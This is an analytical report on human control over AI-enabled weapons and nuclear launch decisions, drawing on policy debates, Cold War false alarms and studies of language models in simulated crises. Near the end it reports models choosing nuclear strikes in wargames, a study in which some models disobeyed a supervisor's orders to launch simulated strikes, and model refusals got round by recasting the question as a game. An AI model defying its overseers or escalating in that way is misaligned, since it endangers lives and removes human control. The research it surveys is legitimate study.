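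Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight if they target at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree in advance which judgments people must keep, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as targeting. He points out that in British practice, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. Checking the map would help with the legal question, but a lawful strike can still turn an ally or a local population against the force that carried it out.

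Military records could help show whether the officers who approved targets had real control over the decision. The most useful records would be those showing what was on each officer's screen, how long the officer spent on each target, and how many targets the officer rejected. A low rejection rate alone would not establish control, because it could mean either that the recommendations were good or that nobody was checking them. Commanders could tell the difference in exercises by adding some schools and embassies to the target list and counting how many the officers rejected.

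## What does meaningful human control require, and can it be had when time is short?

Campaigners began asking for "meaningful human control" because an officer can approve a target without being able to judge it, and the military can still report that a human made the decision. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, trace the phrase to a 2013 paper on British policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. The idea became a major theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. Its supporters left the details open to encourage agreement, but Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition the phrase could become an "empty platitude".

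### Three definitions

Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote a briefing for UN delegates in 2016. In Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, they start from two premises. Most people would not accept a machine that uses force with no human control at all, and someone who presses a "fire" button on a computer's prompting, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not supply that control. They list four things that strengthen it:

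- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting
- timely human action, and the possibility of timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

Horowitz and Scharre looked instead at how people control the weapons they already have, and found three components:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons
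- they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful
- designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, so that people can control it effectively

A month later their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), presented these to the UN delegates. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) added that the testing should take place in a realistic environment, but took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

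Horowitz and Scharre don't think that haste or reliance on machines rules out control. Their example is a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot knows about it comes from sensors and computers, yet they say he has meaningful human control. How much information he needs is less clear, because their test is whether people have enough to ensure that their action is lawful "given what they know". The F-15 pilots who shot down the Black Hawks over Iraq would pass a lenient version of this test, since an attack on Iraqi helicopters there might well have been lawful, but would fail a strict one because they didn't know whose helicopters they were.

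The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract definition in 2018, with two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for the results. An ordinary landmine fails the tracking condition because it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. Tracking can improve as machines do, so by this definition a more capable weapon could be under better human control than a crude one.

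Most of these conditions presuppose situation awareness, but they place it with different people and at different times.

| Condition | Who has to be aware | When |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, conscious decision with enough information | The operator | When deciding to use the weapon |
| Accurate information about aim, technology and setting | The user, often a commander | Before starting the attack |
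| Timely action and intervention | Whoever starts the attack, and the person or system that can stop it | While the information is still valid |
| Tracking | The machine, in the sense of detecting the facts and responding to them | Throughout |
| Tracing | At least one designer, commander or operator | Mostly beforehand |
| Testing, reliability and accountability | Testers, trainers and investigators | Before and after |

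None of the three definitions clearly requires a person to assess each missile in the seconds before a ship fires at it. Roff and Moyes accept that "timely" may mean picoseconds in some cases, and that another system may intervene in place of a person. But a person has to start the process while the information behind it is still relevant. The school strike in Minab failed that condition because the officers relied on data that was years out of date.

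### Why insist on control?

Horowitz and Scharre describe three worries behind the demand for meaningful human control. People may lose the ability to control their weapons, nobody may be accountable when a weapon hits the wrong target, and people may stop being morally responsible for killing. How long each worry lasts depends on which version of the claim "only people can do it" the worry is based on.

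If the case for human control rests on machines performing worse today, it weakens as they improve. Anthropic has made an argument of this kind. In early 2026 it refused to accept changes to a Pentagon contract that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon retaliated with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". That February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. His claim concerned models like Claude, so it has little bearing on a ship's gun that follows fixed rules, and it could stop being true as models improve.

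The arguments that machines could never understand a new situation are weak. Even if they were sound, they would support keeping people in control only where something unfamiliar might come up, though that need would last as long as war produces new situations.

Accountability and moral responsibility don't depend on the machine's error rate. Suppose an autonomous weapon makes half as many fatal mistakes as a crew, and then destroys a hospital. The commander who launched it didn't choose the hospital, and the engineers may have done their jobs properly. Roff and Moyes point out that a commander answers for subordinates' crimes only if he had effective control over them, so a weapon outside anyone's control could leave a gap in accountability. Roff has suggested treating such weapons like the marine mammals that some navies train to find mines. A handler who trained or looked after them badly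 would be guilty of neglecting a duty.

It is easy to name a responsible person but harder to hold them responsible fairly, because someone who had three seconds and one label on a screen could hardly have known better. The moral argument for human control is therefore also an argument for giving people enough time and information, and a rule that only requires someone to sign off does little to satisfy it.

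Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about whether it adds anything to existing law. Some see it as a design principle that helps people follow that law. Others would ban a weapon that lacked such control even if it always complied with the rest of the law. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem would remain in that case. One plausible answer is that a weapon can be lawful in normal use and still leave nobody accountable for a malfunction. Whether that justifies giving up a safer weapon is a moral question that better test results won't settle.

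### What the law of war asks people to judge

Three rules matter most. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what they feasibly can to verify the target, limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

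All three depend on context. A lorry is normally a civilian object, but it becomes a target when an army uses it to carry missiles. Destroying a bridge may be worthwhile at noon, when an enemy column is about to cross it, but gain almost nothing that evening. A soldier is a lawful target until he surrenders. Software might recognise the lorry, the bridge and the soldier perfectly and still not detect what the lorry is carrying, when the column will cross or whether the soldier has surrendered.

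The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people have to make these assessments, because the obligations fall on people, not weapons. Roff and Moyes similarly infer from Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", that its drafters expected people to use their judgment on each attack. The inference is reasonable, but the drafters finished in 1977 and weren't thinking about weapons that choose targets. The United States has also never ratified the protocol, although it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding.

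Much then depends on what counts as one attack. An attack can include several shots at several objects, and nobody has settled how far apart the objects may be or how long the attack may last. If an army could call a week of drone strikes across a province a single attack, one legal judgment at the start would cover all of them. Roff and Moyes want to require meaningful human control partly to prevent attacks from being defined this broadly. Under their version, a weapon couldn't go from one attack to the next without a new human order, and a general's approval of the whole campaign wouldn't count as one.

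Shooting down a missile raises fewer of these difficulties. A missile has nobody on board and is plainly military, so nearly all of the legal question is whether the object really is a missile. A captain can consider most of the other legal issues, such as where debris might fall, before anything appears on the radar.

### Rival answers to the shortage of time

How well a form of control works when time is short depends on the task. In a defensive case, a ship has 22 seconds to fire at a fast sea-skimming missile. In an offensive case, a drone is hunting for mobile missile launchers that stop for only a few minutes, and the enemy is jamming its radio. Such jamming disables most of today's drones, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which is a large part of why drones that can complete the mission on their own are appealing.

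The strictest proposal requires a person to approve every attack. On the ship, this tends to produce the button-pressing that Roff and Moyes ruled out, because the operator has little chance to check the label. The jammed drone can't receive approval, so the rule would force it to wait or turn back. The attacker then usually loses a chance to destroy a launcher, whereas the ship's crew could die if the ship holds fire. Waiting does more harm if the launcher is about to fire at a city, but in general only the attacker can choose to wait, which is a good reason to set stricter requirements for offensive weapons.

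#### Setting limits in advance

In 2021 the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. It would limit the types of target other autonomous weapons could attack and the area, duration and scale of their use. They could be used only where no civilians are present, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

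A ship's captain could let the system fire by itself for the next hour, but only at approaching objects that are within 20 kilometres, below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. Iran Air 655, climbing through 3,900 metres, would have been outside those limits. So would a navy jet coming in to land at about 70 metres per second, the kind of aircraft the *Gettysburg* shot down in 2024.

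The speed limit would also exclude most attack drones. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in Russia's air campaign in October 2025. A Shahed flies at about 50 metres per second, so it needs more than nine minutes to cover 28 kilometres. The crew could identify a single drone themselves in that time, though perhaps not fifty at once. Well-chosen limits therefore give the machine only the targets that people are too slow to handle.

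For the launcher-hunting drone, area and duration matter more. Suppose it mistakes 1% of the civilian lorries it sees for launchers. If it searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, passes 40 lorries and finds no real launcher, the chance that it attacks a lorry is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

If the commander allowed only a tenth of the area and a quarter of the time, the drone would pass about one lorry and the risk would fall to 1%, with no change to the software. Roff and Moyes argue more generally that commanders are less able to predict the results of a weapon that operates over a wider area and for longer.

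Limits fail when the facts change after someone sets them. A refugee convoy may enter the search area ten minutes after launch, and a jammed drone can't receive an order to stop. Such a change is much less likely during an hour's defence of a ship at sea than during a search of farmland near a front line.

#### Different levels for different weapons

The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini would vary the amount of control. They build on a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

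1. A person chooses the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software chooses a target and a person has to approve it.
4. Software chooses a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. Software chooses and attacks without anyone's involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want strict control by default, with states agreeing on exceptions for particular uses. Defence against incoming missiles is the clearest candidate for a lower level of control, so the ship could operate at the fourth. The drone would need a person to choose or approve its target, so again it couldn't attack while jammed.

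This fits the evidence about time better than a single rule would. But the levels are less distinct than they look. In Rovira's experiment, people followed wrong advice even when the software showed them every option in ranked order, so choosing from a list may give an officer little more control than approving one target. The fourth level is also nearly the same as the fifth when the time limit is two or three seconds, though a supervisor could still prevent a second wrong shot after seeing the first.

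#### Certification

Cummings would replace meaningful human control with what she calls meaningful human certification. Before using an autonomous weapon, a military would have to show through rigorous testing that the weapon performs better than people in similar circumstances. People would then make the main judgment during testing, when they have months to decide, instead of on the battlefield.

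It suits the ship well, because a navy can fire practice missiles at the system in many conditions and physics limits what a real one can do. The number of tests may still be large. To be 95% confident that a system picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 encounters, testers need about 3,000 trials without a single mistake:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

They may need to start again after a software update. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. This is a serious problem for the drone, because the enemy can disguise launchers as lorries or put decoys beside a school.

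Certification can't entirely replace the other conditions. A certified weapon is still wrong to use in some places, and somebody has to decide whether a particular place is one of them. But unlike the other proposals, certification provides evidence that the machine will stay within the limits a commander sets.

#### Command instead of control

Officers give their soldiers orders and limits, train the unit, and answer for how they led it, but they don't control each shot. Some people think officers should command autonomous weapons in the same way. Roff and Moyes quote the lawyer Geoffrey Corn, who wrote in 2014 that such a weapon should be subordinate to responsible command "like the soldier". On that view, a captain who put the ship's defences into automatic mode, under proper orders and for a good reason, would be in command of every shot the defences fired.

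Roff and Moyes object that Corn doesn't explain how a machine could be subordinate in the way a soldier is. A soldier who sees children beside a launcher can grasp that the officer wouldn't want the attack, and may have a legal duty to refuse. Punishment can also deter a soldier. An officer who gives the drone the same order has to foresee the children or rely on the software to recognise why they matter. The idea of command explains quite well who should answer for the weapon, but it gives no separate reason to trust the weapon.

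For the ship, meaningful control is possible if people exercise it mostly beforehand, by testing the system, setting narrow limits and deciding when to turn it on. The crew also needs enough awareness of the wider situation to know when to turn it off. The same approach could also work for a drone attacking warships in an empty stretch of sea. A drone searching for targets among civilians is much harder to justify, because the most important facts are likely to change after launch.

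### US policy

American policy already treats urgent defence differently. The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials have to review most such weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against urgent or massed attacks are exempt from these reviews if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. The directive doesn't apply to mines, even though they also go off without anyone choosing the victim.

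The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require meaningful human control. A commander could meet that standard by setting limits and launching the weapon, without any power to recall it. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clarify such ambiguities. CNAS (2023) noted that the wording on human judgment had been central to the US position at the UN, so changing it would have been very significant. Michael Horowitz, by then the Pentagon official presenting the revision, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

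In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Democrats in Congress feared the administration wanted to weaken safety procedures and human input. The directive's wording matters more now because the Pentagon wants AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If companies can't set their own conditions, the only remaining protections are the law and the military's own policies.

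CSIS wants the definition to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the attack. This would close a gap, because a future battle-management program could choose whom to attack while the drones under it only followed instructions. But the proposed definition still applies only to systems that can attack without further human intervention. It would not cover a system like Maven, as the Pentagon describes it, even if the officers approving its recommendations understood little. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions, and argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI in weapons has exposed a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

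Written policy also works only if people follow it. In October 2026 GAO published a review of Pentagon AI projects that included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials admitted such projects don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

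### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that the states have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a text.

The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was a chance to start negotiating binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account from the side of those who want a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the small hours of Saturday, 21 November, its supporters had retreated to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly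 objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final text commits states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Countries have not settled what the instrument will contain or whether it will bind anyone. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the same two countries. Løvold expects governments that want binding rules to pursue them elsewhere. They could agree on a treaty among themselves, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out.

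Existing law still applies to every use of these weapons, but the conference failed to agree on answers to the questions that law leaves open, such as how long one attack may last and how much the person who orders it must know.

### The US-China understanding

The United States and China, the two leading military AI powers, may have agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to this. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

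Both governments may have meant it, but the understanding has no public definitions and no known way to check compliance. "Involved" could describe a captain who spent a week choosing the limits for his ship's defences, or an officer who approved a target after 20 seconds. The understanding would rule out a weapon that nobody had ordered into action, but hardly any military would want such a weapon.

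## Can any part of a nuclear launch decision be left to a machine?

A promise to keep humans involved matters most for nuclear weapons, because a single wrong decision could kill millions. No leader has had to decide whether to respond to a nuclear missile attack, so the evidence comes from false alarms and simulations.

### How long does a leader have?

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives the warning times US systems could provide during the Cold War.

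| System | Period | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range radars | From the early 1960s | About 15 minutes |
| Radars watching for missiles from nearby submarines | From the later 1960s | 3–7 minutes |
| Satellites that detect the heat of a launch | From about 1970 | 25–30 minutes |

Robert Gates, a White House aide in the late 1970s and later defence secretary, estimated that a president would get only three to seven minutes of this time. Officers need the rest to check the alarm, reach the president and get orders to the missile crews before the warheads land. These figures date from the Cold War, but ballistic missiles take about as long to arrive today.

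The deadline is partly a matter of policy. It applies to missiles in silos and bombers on runways, which an attack could destroy, but a submarine at sea could retaliate days later. A government willing to rely on its submarines can therefore give itself much more time, unlike a captain facing a sea-skimming missile, who can't extend his 22 seconds. Until the late 1970s, US planners had expected to confirm that an attack was happening before retaliating. Bruce Blair, an analyst and former missile launch officer, thought they weakened an important safeguard when they made "launch under attack" a standard option.

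### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. A simulated attack meant for testing a computer had got into the live warning display. According to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), the display had all the signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The same false picture appeared at the Pentagon and the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces.

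Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained in a memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), how officers had caught the error. The Pentagon and the bomber headquarters also received data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed that it didn't match the display. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars and satellites were working and had detected no missiles or launches. An emergency conference ruled the attack false in less than six minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

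A less reassuring account, in a later collection of documents from the National Security Archive, says that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that after eight minutes NORAD concluded that an attack "was underway". Brown was defending his department's system, so his timings deserve some caution. Gates told the best-known story about the alarm. He wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. and was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Notes that Brzezinski's assistant William Odom made at the time cast doubt on this, and Brzezinski may have confused two alarms.

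On 3 June 1980, a NORAD computer began sending false numbers. Its routine messages normally reported "000" missiles, but some zeros changed to twos, so command centres saw reports of 2 and then 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors showed nothing unusual, and commanders took the response no further. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (White House, 1980), a memo dated 6 June, records almost identical false data that afternoon. Some crews started their engines again, but this time officers resolved the alarm without an emergency conference.

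The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although Brown told Carter that engineers couldn't get it to fail again in tests. Brown expected more false alarms but argued that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irreversible mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan, however, argued that if the same error had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

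These alarms support automating some of the work but not the launch. The sensors were right each time, and the error arose in the computers that passed on or displayed their data. Software could have checked the display against the sensors in a fraction of a second, but an automated system that launched missiles based on the display alone would have started a nuclear war.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

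Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow, and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, described the night in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The computer reported one US missile and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more, and the alert changed to "missile strike".

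Petrov's instructions were to base his report on the computer, but he had several reasons to doubt the alert. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles. The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and it seemed suspiciously strong and clear to him. He thought a country starting a nuclear war would send far more than five missiles. He also believed that people across the ocean were like him and "probably don't want war", as he says in WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017).

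He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew he had been right. RFE/RL reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

Petrov put the odds of a false alarm at 50-50 and said he was never sure. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he told the BBC. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues, who had learned to give and obey orders, would have reported an attack.

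Petrov's one correct guess at even odds is weak evidence that people in general can be trusted with such decisions. He wasn't the last person who could have stopped a launch, since his superiors would have had to act on his report. But a machine that followed his instructions would have reported an attack. A better machine could have taken account of the radars and the small number of missiles. Giving it a reasonable estimate of how likely the Americans were to attack that night would have been harder.

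### How likely is an attack after an alarm?

Bayes' rule shows how much that estimate matters. Let p be the prior, meaning the probability of an attack on a given day before any alarm. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. After an alarm, the probability of an attack is:

0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001 × (1 − p))

The table gives the result for a quiet day and for a day in a severe crisis. It also gives the result when a second, independent sensor of the same quality confirms the alarm and when it does not.

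| | Prior of 1 in 100,000 | Prior of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 50% |
| Two independent alarms | 91% | 99.9% |
| One alarm, second sensor silent | 0.01% | 1% |

The same alarm from the same sensor means a 1% chance of attack on the quiet day and a 50% chance during the crisis, because the prior depends on the political context. This supports Sagan's worry, since a false alarm during a crisis is more dangerous even if officers reason perfectly. Even a 91% chance of attack could be too low to justify a launch, given the harm a mistaken launch would do.

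A sensor that detects nothing is evidence against an attack only if it could have detected one by then. Ground radar can't detect a missile that is still below the horizon, so the radar operators' report to Petrov that they had detected no missiles was weaker evidence in the first few minutes than it would have been later.

#### Are the sensors really independent?

Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so their false alarms tend to have different causes. Sunlight on clouds triggered the Soviet satellite's false alarm, while in 1960 a US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon. Two such sensors give fairly independent evidence if officers can see the data from each directly. But if the data pass through a shared computer, one error can affect all of them, as in 1979, when three command centres displayed the same false attack. The five launch alerts Petrov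 received also came from one warning system, so they weren't independent.

Even a small overlap greatly weakens the evidence from two alarms. Suppose one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that also sets off the second. With the lower prior, two alarms then make an attack about 9% likely instead of 91%. An enemy who hacked both sensors could create such an overlap deliberately.

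#### Could a machine supply the prior?

A machine could estimate the prior probability of an attack from reports of troop movements, diplomatic messages and the other side's alert levels, but it would have nothing to check the estimate against. James Johnson points out in his summary for CSIS that, without data on nuclear war, AI would have to learn from simulations how a nuclear-armed opponent might behave.

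History gives only a rough upper limit on the daily chance of a nuclear attack. If that chance had been 1 in 10,000, the probability of 80 years without an attack would have been about 5%. A daily chance that high is therefore unlikely, but we can't use the record to tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million. After one alarm, the probability of an attack would be about 1% with the first of those priors and 0.01% with the second. The record is also of little use for estimating the chance during the few days of crisis, when the estimate matters most.

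People have no better data. Relations between the superpowers were very bad in 1983, so a machine that raised its prior probability of attack with political tension might have taken the alarm more seriously than Petrov did. His belief that Americans didn't want war was reasonable, but he couldn't have proved it. A machine could do the arithmetic for a range of priors and show leaders how much the answer depends on the one they choose, but choosing it would still be a political judgment.

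### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models do in invented crises, mostly once the crisis is under way. These tests are therefore more relevant to the advice that software might give a leader. They don't cover Petrov's job, which was to judge whether an alarm was real.

In the simulations in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a single language model controlled all eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The available actions ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In a scenario that began peacefully, GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions, compared with about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. One reason that version generated was "We have it! Let's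 use it."

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT models with 214 national security experts in a fictional clash between the United States and China, with no nuclear option. On about half of the 21 possible actions, the models and experts didn't differ significantly. On the others, the models were sometimes more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the results, which is a serious flaw in a simulation of how people decide.

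Those models are now well out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, and each could announce one action in public and choose another in private. Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which included surrender.

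GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline and in 17% of those without. This is worrying because real launch decisions have deadlines too. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

A model's move led to all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose all-out war once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents escalated to all-out war. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself, but in his main text he attributes both cases to the accident rule.

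Two studies from August 2026 also tested GPT-5.2. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a board game in which a nuclear launch always wins and the opponent can't retaliate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models written crises with five possible responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. GPT-5.2's results differ widely across the three studies.

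| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a long crisis | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a board game | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of responses |

These figures measure different things, but they show how much the results depend on the task. Touchent's instructions left out civilians and ethics, and said that the leadership expected to win. Several models refused to answer when he asked directly about nuclear use, so he presented the choice as a move in an academic game. When an English prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese instead of English, its launch rate in one scenario fell from 93% to 37%.

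These percentages don't predict what a model would do in a real crisis. The countries or crises are invented, and the studies by Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with human players, but their game had no nuclear weapons.

The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found is harder to dismiss. They put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. In 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. A leader with a few minutes might ask only once and never learn that the model could easily have given different advice. Models threatened nuclear use in 8% to 22% of responses, depending on the model, and chose it much less often. The options didn't include asking for more information,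 which a sensible adviser might want to do first.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. If a real system could disobey in this way, instructing it to wait for permission wouldn't be enough, and engineers would have to keep it physically disconnected from the weapons.

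### Could machines start a war before anyone understands it?

Suppose one side's software mistakes a harmless signal for an attack and puts its forces on alert. The other side's sensors detect the alert, and its software responds with a higher one, which looks to the first side like confirmation of the attack. Reporters asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction after the false alarms of 1980, and one official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

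Speed affects whether people can step in to stop the spiral, though it wouldn't necessarily cause one. If each side answered an alert with a milder one, the crisis would die down at any speed. Six responses take an hour if people spend ten minutes on each, but only a minute if software spends ten seconds on each. By Brown's account, officers in 1979 needed up to six minutes to establish that the attack was false. That would have been soon enough to stop the slower exchange during its first step, but up to five minutes after the faster one had finished.

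Under Payne's accident rule, only the side that had the accident knew it was one, and its opponent saw only the escalation. Two governments could clear this up by telephone, but they would need time to call and a reason to believe each other.

The contrary argument is that better machines give leaders more time. The US warning time for an intercontinental attack grew from about 15 minutes to nearly 30 when satellites supplemented radar. If software cut the time needed to check an alarm from six minutes to one, a president with five minutes to decide would have ten. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges it "somewhat likely" that AI will increase escalation in the near term, partly because leaders will have less time, but adds that early-warning and communication tools could offset or even reverse the damage to crisis management.

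Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether governments use the minutes they gain to check the alarm again or to plan on launching sooner. Satellite warning, for example, made launching under attack more practical. Software that only warns and checks is much safer than software that also raises the alert level of nuclear forces, because an opponent can see the higher alert level and react to it.

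### Automatic retaliation

In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter that came close to automatic retaliation. Soviet leaders feared that a US strike could kill them before they gave any orders. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter could begin a launch under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. It was only semi-automatic, because a few officers in a deep bunker then had to fire the rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

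The main argument for such a system is that it makes a surprise attack pointless, since killing the leaders wouldn't prevent retaliation. It could also make leaders more patient, because they have less reason to launch on a doubtful alarm if they know their country can strike back after they are dead. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States should consider its own AI-based system, because faster and stealthier weapons could leave a president too little time to respond. Payne cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because people have less control over them.

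The risk of an automated launch depends heavily on what triggers it. Nuclear explosions on a country's own territory are much better evidence of an attack than a missile warning, so a system that waits for them is far less likely to act on a false alarm. A system meant to save time has to act on warnings, and it could have launched during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 or 1983. But even with explosions as the trigger, a weapons accident or a terrorist bomb, combined with a communications failure, might look like the start of a war. The sensors might also fail to identify which country was responsible.

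Bruce Blair, who learned about Perimeter after the Cold War, was uneasy that it put launch orders in the hands of a few people and relied on so much automation. Secrecy is another weakness, because a system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

Supporters and critics also disagree about whether anyone should be able to call off retaliation. The threat of certain retaliation may save millions of lives by deterring an attack, but once an attack has happened, carrying out the threat would kill millions of people without bringing anyone back. A surviving officer could refuse to do it, which is a good reason to want a person there. But an enemy who expects the officer to refuse has less to fear, so some strategists would rather leave the person out. A country with submarines that can survive an attack has much less need to accept this trade-off, because its enemy can't count on destroying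 all its weapons or killing everyone who could order their use.

### What have governments promised?

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan; the other two nuclear-armed states are Israel and North Korea. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

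The understanding that Scott Bessent described after the Trump–Xi meeting in November 2026 covers military decisions made with AI in general. This makes it broader than the 2024 statement, which specifies a particular decision, but also harder to apply.

Formal arms control is doing badly. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. A review conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement the same year. Perry World House nevertheless sees AI in nuclear systems as a more promising subject for cooperation than many others.

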